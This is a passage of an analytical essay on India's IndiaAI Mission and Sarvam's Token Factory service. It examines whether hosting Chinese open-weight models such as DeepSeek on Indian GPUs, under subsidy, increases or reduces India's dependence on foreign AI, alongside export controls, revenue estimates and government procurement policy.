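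MeitY could ask for the logs itself. If the agreement doesn't already give it a right to them, it could make them a condition of the next stage of support. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, may also be able to investigate. When a ministry gives a grant or loan for a specific purpose, the auditor can examine how the ministry checked that the recipient met the conditions, and can inspect the recipient's books to do so. It's unclear whether this power covers a discount paid through a cloud company in exchange for convertible debentures. Citizens can request the funding agreement under the Right to Information Act, but the ministry can withhold commercial secrets unless disclosure serves a greater public interest.

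How much private money the subsidy freed depends on what Sarvam would have done without it, which no log or invoice would show. The best evidence would be the company's plans from before April 2025, when the government selected it. The subsidy freed a good deal of money if Sarvam's board had already approved a budget for training a model of that size at full price, but probably none if the company planned to keep adapting models like Mistral's.

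## Dependence: whether selling Chinese models works against the Mission

Suppose Sarvam paid for every GPU behind Token Factory and kept to every term of its support. Some critics would still object. The government backed Sarvam to make India less dependent on foreign AI, they think, and the company is now adding to that dependence. Their argument has three premises:

1. The IndiaAI Mission exists to reduce India's reliance on foreign AI.
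2. Selling access to Chinese models increases that reliance.
3. A company that accepts support for a purpose should not work against that purpose.

If all three premises are true, Sarvam shouldn't sell access to DeepSeek, whoever pays for the chips. Krishnan answered that AI companies need revenue, but that doesn't refute any of them.

### What the Mission is for

The first premise is true, though the Mission has other aims. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) lists datasets, AI skills, startup finance and application development among the Mission's components. A startup could draw on several of these to build a crop-disease app on a foreign model.

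Officials don't expect India to do without foreign technology either. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that Krishnan told a summit in Washington in June 2026 that it was widely recognized that no country could build the entire AI ecosystem alone. He said India and the United States both wanted to depend less on any single country or source of supply. The Mission's aim makes most sense as reducing reliance that could hurt India, and some kinds of reliance are much more dangerous than others.

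### When a foreign service stops

Krishnan had in mind a US Commerce Department order of 12 June, which required Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The next day Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for every customer "to ensure compliance", Business Today (2026) reported. The other Claude models kept running. Anthropic restored the two models on 1 July, according to an October analysis by Lawfare, an American site on national security law.

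An Indian company that had built a product on Fable 5 therefore lost access to the model for more than two weeks through no fault of its own. It had no copy to fall back on, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private, and Anthropic could not have helped.

On 25 June, while the models were still off, Krishnan said "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" in technology that India builds into public services. The Americans had indicated to him that access would not be a problem for "trusted partners". That assurance has some value, but the US government decides which partners it trusts and can reverse that decision.

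India has a lot to lose from a longer cutoff. By May, ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India, Google's Gemini had 229 million and Claude had 72.3 million, according to figures Dhruvaraj cites from the market research company Sensor Tower. Many of those people could manage without a chatbot for a fortnight, but a hospital or tax office that had rebuilt its procedures around one could not.

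Token Factory reduces this risk for customers who move to it from a foreign service. If Beijing ordered DeepSeek to stop serving Indians, the copy of its model on Sarvam's GPUs would keep working. If Sarvam dropped the model or went out of business, another Indian host could download the same weights and take over its customers, which no host could do with Fable 5.

### What happens to downloaded weights

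Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can delete Sarvam's copy of DeepSeek's weights in Bengaluru. That copy would work as before even if DeepSeek took its weights off public sites and put a stricter licence on its next release.

This arrangement fits Kumar's definition of independence fairly well. In June he described sovereign AI as countries and companies "being able to use and improve AI systems within their own perimeters", and warned that anyone whose main technology has "external control loops" is vulnerable. Sarvam can run DeepSeek's model inside India, train it further and keep using it without anyone's permission. By this definition, the founders contradicted themselves less than critics thought. Raghavan's warning about "importing intelligence" is harder to reconcile with the catalogue, because DeepSeek did the original training.

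Downloaded weights become outdated. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and by November 2026 Sarvam was selling Kimi K3.1 Pro. A bank that uses a model to sort complaints could keep the same one for years and hardly notice. Secure access to today's model would help software companies and security teams only temporarily, because the companies would fall behind competitors with better coding models and the teams would have to defend their networks against attackers who had them.

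Customers can also come to depend on a supplier's models in ways that licences don't cover. Changing models on Token Factory takes one line of code, but a company may have spent months adjusting its prompts and tests to DeepSeek's behaviour. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), noted that the wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models may change which countries rely on which technology. An Indian company that has built everything around DeepSeek would be reluctant to switch and would want DeepSeek's next model too.

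### Who makes the next model

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, a month before Token Factory opened. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The Chinese models in Sarvam's catalogue have published weights, so the draft should not affect them.

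Future models are less certain. Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing, but Beijing would still decide whether to approve them. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the announcement, before the rules were final. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas, citing a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba would presumably need the same clearance for any new model that used a listed technology.

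The draft also leaves out access through APIs, websites and apps. If Beijing tightened the rules, it would supervise the release of weights for use on Indian servers more closely, but an Indian company could still send its prompts to DeepSeek's servers in China without any new Chinese restriction. Indian officials worry most about this second form of access, yet it would be the easiest to get.

Beijing has considered going further. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials have held private talks since June about foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and the options included keeping the most capable future models in China. Its July assessment was that Chinese open models were not about to disappear, but that nobody should assume every future release would be open.

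There is also evidence that China will keep supporting open models. Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July, and Trivium China, in *Regulating open source* (2026), took this as a sign that China would not abandon it. Leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, but Asia Society thought the consensus on openness might be less durable than they believed.

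China has a practical reason to keep releasing model weights. America's four biggest technology firms put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, while China's biggest firms combined put in less than $40 billion, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. China can't match that hardware, so it publishes models and lets developers elsewhere improve them. This reason could last for years, but it would weaken if Chinese companies got enough chips to run their models for users worldwide, or if officials decided that the models had become too useful to attackers.

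India can do little about any of this except learn to train good models itself. Token Factory doesn't prevent that, but it doesn't help anyone learn how either, because a company with DeepSeek's weights has the result of the training but not the data, the failed experiments or the people who know why they failed.

Sarvam also depends on imported chips, whether it runs Chinese or Indian models. A March profile of the company in Business Today (2026) includes an account of the layers that sovereignty requires, according to which India "will have to import" its chips, perhaps for five years. Token Factory will need more chips as it grows, and would need them just as much if it sold only Sarvam 105B.

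### Which customers change suppliers

Whether Token Factory increases India's reliance on foreign AI depends on what its customers would otherwise have used. The table shows the effect when a customer starts using DeepSeek on Token Factory.

| What the customer would otherwise use | Reliance on a foreign service | Reliance on a foreign-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Claude | Falls | No change |
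| DeepSeek's own service | Falls | No change |
| DeepSeek from another Indian host | No change | No change |
| Sarvam 105B | No change | Rises |
| No AI at all | No change | Rises |

The second premise is therefore false for customers who leave a foreign service and true for those who would have chosen an Indian model. Sarvam hasn't published how many of each it has, but the market gives some idea. Of the 257 AI models on sale worldwide in August, two came from India, according to Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026), and American and Chinese models handled almost all of India's AI work. With so few Indian models in use, most of Token Factory's business must come from customers who wouldn't have chosen one.

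Whether a Chinese model displaces an Indian one also depends on the type of work. A programmer who couldn't get GLM-5.3 from Sarvam would be much more likely to use Claude than Sarvam 105B, which probably trails far behind in coding. But Sarvam 105B is cheap and designed for work like answering customers in Tamil. If a company picks DeepSeek for that work because the name is familiar, DeepSeek has displaced an Indian model that could have done the job.

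Kumar made a similar argument about the country as a whole. He wrote that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them, so running the models in India replaces imports. Rediff adds that he gave low cost, short delays and data residency as reasons for Indian companies to switch.

Kumar's figure is hard to check. If "a few" means three trillion, the 450 billion tokens a day that Sarvam reported for one DeepSeek model would be 15% of all the tokens India uses, a remarkable share for a service that had only just opened to the public. Some of the traffic may come from abroad, or Sarvam may count cached tokens that Kumar's estimate leaves out. But even if his figure is far off, he is very likely right that India imports most of its tokens, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are so popular there.

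Replacing those imports also keeps more money in India. An Indian business that pays for Claude sends its fee to an American company. If it pays Sarvam for DeepSeek instead, the fee goes to an Indian company, and DeepSeek gets nothing if the model's licence is as permissive as R1's. Part of the money still leaves India, because Sarvam has to buy or rent Nvidia's chips.

### Can hosting pay for Indian models?

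Krishnan and Bordoloi both defended Token Factory as a source of income. Bordoloi argued that inference revenue keeps Sarvam in business while it does the harder work of building models. The revenue does help, but it is probably small compared with the cost of training.

Sarvam's revenue was ₹45.1 crore in the year to March 2026, up from ₹1.5 crore the year before, according to Dhruvaraj. The company hasn't published revenue for Token Factory alone, but its reported DeepSeek traffic allows a rough estimate. If 90% of the 450 billion tokens a day are cached input, 8% are new input and 2% are output, a plausible mix for agents, the traffic would bring in about ₹40 crore a year at list prices. That is nearly as much as the whole company's revenue that year.

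GPUs, electricity and engineers would take most of that. If a quarter were left, Sarvam would have ₹10 crore to spend on training, about 4% of the rental bill for its first allotment of GPUs under the Mission. The trillion-parameter model will cost far more, and most of the money will come from investors and whatever the Mission contributes. Token sales matter mainly because they help persuade investors that Sarvam has a business.

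Hosting may help Sarvam's own models in other ways. Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters, and its successors are presumably no smaller. Engineers who have learned to split such a model across many GPUs and keep it fast will have less to learn when Sarvam's own large model is ready. Dhruvaraj reported that Sarvam has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. Sarvam also has a $1.5 billion data centre partnership with HCLTech in the state of Odisha. It can use this hardware to serve an Indian model as soon as it loads the model's weights.

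The danger for the Mission is that Sarvam loses interest in building models. Sarvam can't rent out a GPU by the token while using it for a long and risky training run. If the Chinese companies keep giving away better models than Sarvam can make, Sarvam's investors may reasonably ask why it spends hundreds of crores on its own. Sarvam was founded to build Indian models, but it could end up as a company that mainly hosts models and has a small research department, without anyone making a dishonest decision.

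There is no sign yet that selling Chinese models works against the Mission. Sarvam is still working on the larger model, it sells its own 105B model at the lowest price in the catalogue, and MeitY can withhold support if the work stalls. But a finished model would be better evidence than any of these. Sarvam could also publish the share of Token Factory's traffic and income that comes from its own models. If that share did not fall as the service grew, the fear that Chinese models will displace Sarvam's own would look exaggerated. So far the company has announced traffic for a DeepSeek model, which makes the hosting business look good.

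### What a supported company owes

The third premise can mean two things. It might mean that a company must do the job it took the support for. It might also mean that nothing in any part of the company's business may make the job's larger purpose harder to achieve.

Suppose a state government helps a seed company breed a wheat that survives drought. The company also sells imported seed, which farmers need for this season's planting. Few people would think it had betrayed the state as long as the breeding went ahead, even though each sale of imported seed slightly reduces demand for the new wheat. They would object if the company neglected its breeding, and they might ridicule it if it had spent the year warning farmers about foreign seed.

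Companies that nobody has complained about would also breach the broader duty. The Mission chose Tech Mahindra, an IT services company, to develop models, and Tech Mahindra also helps clients use Microsoft's AI products. Those products depend on a foreign service, whereas DeepSeek running on an Indian GPU does not. If Sarvam works against the Mission, so does Tech Mahindra, and the reliance involved is more dangerous.

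The narrower duty is easier to defend, and Sarvam has met it so far by delivering the 105B model. The government could impose more in later agreements, such as requiring supported companies to report how much computing they devote to their own models. But a general ban on selling foreign models would cut Sarvam off from customers who need something its own models can't yet do, and most of those customers would go back to American services.

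So the contradiction argument doesn't hold in general, mainly because its second premise is false for most of Sarvam's likely customers. Hosting Chinese models could still work against the Mission if it drew Sarvam away from training.

### Why Sarvam drew the anger

Indian companies had hosted Chinese models long before November 2026. Krutrim, the AI company founded by Bhavish Aggarwal of the ride-hailing company Ola, put DeepSeek's models on its Indian cloud in early 2025, within weeks of R1's release. At about the same time, Yotta launched myShakti, a chatbot built on DeepSeek's model and running in Yotta's own data centre near Mumbai, and advertised it as sovereign. E2E Networks, whose bid set the Mission's price for H100s, also rents out GPUs on which customers can run open-weight models.

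Yotta and E2E earn money from the Mission by supplying subsidised computing, so Sarvam was not the first company to combine public money with Chinese models. But people see Yotta and E2E as GPU owners and don't expect them to care what runs on their machines. Shaastra reports that Bhashini, the government's language translation programme, moved 200 tebibytes of datasets and models from foreign cloud companies to Yotta and cut its costs by 20 to 30%. For Yotta, reducing foreign dependence means moving the work to India, which is compatible with running a Chinese model on its machines.

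Krutrim is a closer comparison because it had also promised Indian models. But when it began hosting DeepSeek, the Mission had not yet chosen any company to build one, and Krutrim was relying on private money.

Sarvam had both the public support and the promise. Bloomberg's story, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026), calls the company the "poster child" for India's effort to create AI suited to its own languages and cultures. Business Standard attributes the scrutiny to the company's selection under the Mission. The founders' speeches added to it. The same catalogue would probably have attracted much less attention if Raghavan had spent that week talking about cheap tokens instead of digital colonies.

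It is reasonable to scrutinize a well-known company more closely, but its fame is a poor measure of how much harm it does. If hosting DeepSeek increases India's dependence, it has done so since Krutrim and Yotta started hosting it. If it reduces dependence, Sarvam deserves the same credit as they do.

### The government's own line on Chinese models

India's government has usually treated Chinese software as a danger when it sends data to China. In June 2020, after a deadly clash on the border, it banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok. The companies behind those apps ran the services themselves and handled their users' data.

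The government's first decisions about DeepSeek followed the same logic. On 29 January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff to avoid AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers and devices, because they put the confidentiality of government documents at risk. The ministry treated the American tool and the Chinese one alike. The next day the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek on Indian servers, which he thought would deal with the privacy concerns.

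Vaishnaw spoke on the same day that the Mission published its call for Indian models, so the government evidently saw no contradiction between asking for an Indian model and hosting a Chinese one while it waited. The policy may still have been unwise, but it is difficult to claim that Sarvam defied the Mission's purpose by doing in 2026 what the minister in charge had proposed.

In November 2025, Bordoloi wrote in *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones?* that the government still could not find a generative AI tool it trusted, because all of them were foreign. He imagined a senior defence official who repeatedly asks a model about hypersonic missiles. Even if the official never uploaded a secret document, the model's operator would learn from the questions what the ministry was thinking about. An open-weight model running on the ministry's own network would keep those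 questions private, wherever its developer was based.

Business Standard reported a stricter proposal on 9 November 2026, a week before Token Factory opened. The paper said the government was likely to push critical sectors such as defence and aerospace towards models developed in India. An official said this could include asking critical departments, in Delhi and in the states, to completely avoid frontier models and agents from non-Indian companies.

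Read literally, that would rule out DeepSeek even on a government server with no outside connection. The case for this is stronger in defence, where a hidden fault in a model could kill people and a hostile developer might be able to plant one in a few hours, than for a department that processes pension claims. The report doesn't make clear whether officials meant to exclude every foreign-trained model or mainly had foreign services in mind, which determines whether those departments could use most of Token Factory's catalogue.

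Krishnan said on 25 November that the government itself uses open-weight models, webindia123 reported. That is compatible with the proposal if the stricter rule applies only to critical work. Ordinary departments could then use any model that runs in India, while sensitive ones would need an Indian model. This division would be sensible, but no official has publicly set it out.

A rule for critical sectors would also give Indian developers customers with no foreign alternative, which Token Factory can't do. Sarvam would then have a reason to keep building models even if everyone else preferred DeepSeek. But the armed forces might have to use a weaker model. One official told Business Standard that some domestic models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of the leading frontier systems. We can't know what that figure means without the name of a test. A model that finds 80% of the faults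 in an aircraft's software could be useful or dangerous, depending on who checks for the rest.

### Champions and everyone else

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think the people arguing about Sarvam's catalogue are missing a deeper fault in the policy that shaped the company's choices. They think the government has picked a few companies as champions and given them scarce computing power, when it should have created the conditions for many companies to try things, fail and try again.

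They would judge India's progress by the range of companies it produces, including makers of chips, software libraries, data banks and security products. They give the trade in stolen prompts as an example, and ask why hundreds of startups aren't trying to supply the tools Indian businesses badly need to test whether an inference provider is safe. They also criticise the committees that allocate computing, which they say need to understand the economics of an AI business, and they want entrepreneurs to be able to tell officials about failures without fear of consequences.

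On this account, Token Factory is to be expected. A company can use subsidised GPUs to learn to build models and still find few customers for those models, because too few businesses in India build products on Indian AI, so it sells what customers will buy. This explanation is plausible, but cheap and capable weights are enough to attract hosts anywhere. American startups host Chinese models too, even though the US has plenty of AI companies.

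The case for concentrating computing rests mostly on training time. A training run that takes 30 days on 4,096 GPUs would take more than eight years on a hundredth as many, even if nothing went wrong. Dividing the chips equally among a hundred applicants would therefore produce only small projects. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that supporting foundation models is a legitimate national priority. The Mission has also spread its support more widely than the word "champions" suggests, with 12 startups approved to develop 20 models, though many of these are small or specialised.

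Bordoloi would not put so much into the race, because he thinks it has too many players and moves too fast for a newcomer. He prefers the example of the early internet, when India built a services industry on existing networks and computers instead of reinventing them. The comparison works better for downloaded weights than for hosted services. An Indian services industry built on Fable 5 would have stopped work in June, but nobody can recall the DeepSeek model that Sarvam has already downloaded, just as nobody could switch off the internet's basic protocols for foreigners.

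The Mission could do far more for small users without giving up on large models. Giving researchers, students and fellows ten times as much as they received would take about another 7% of the subsidies that ThePrint counted. If that money came entirely from the companies building foundation models, their share would fall from 83% to about 76%, and they would still have enough for several large training runs. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since many of the GPUs committed to the scheme had no user. Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, told Shaastra that startups, researchers, universities and public institutions should all have access to the same capabilities. He would gain from that because he sells GPU time, but it would also help the next group of people able to train an Indian model.
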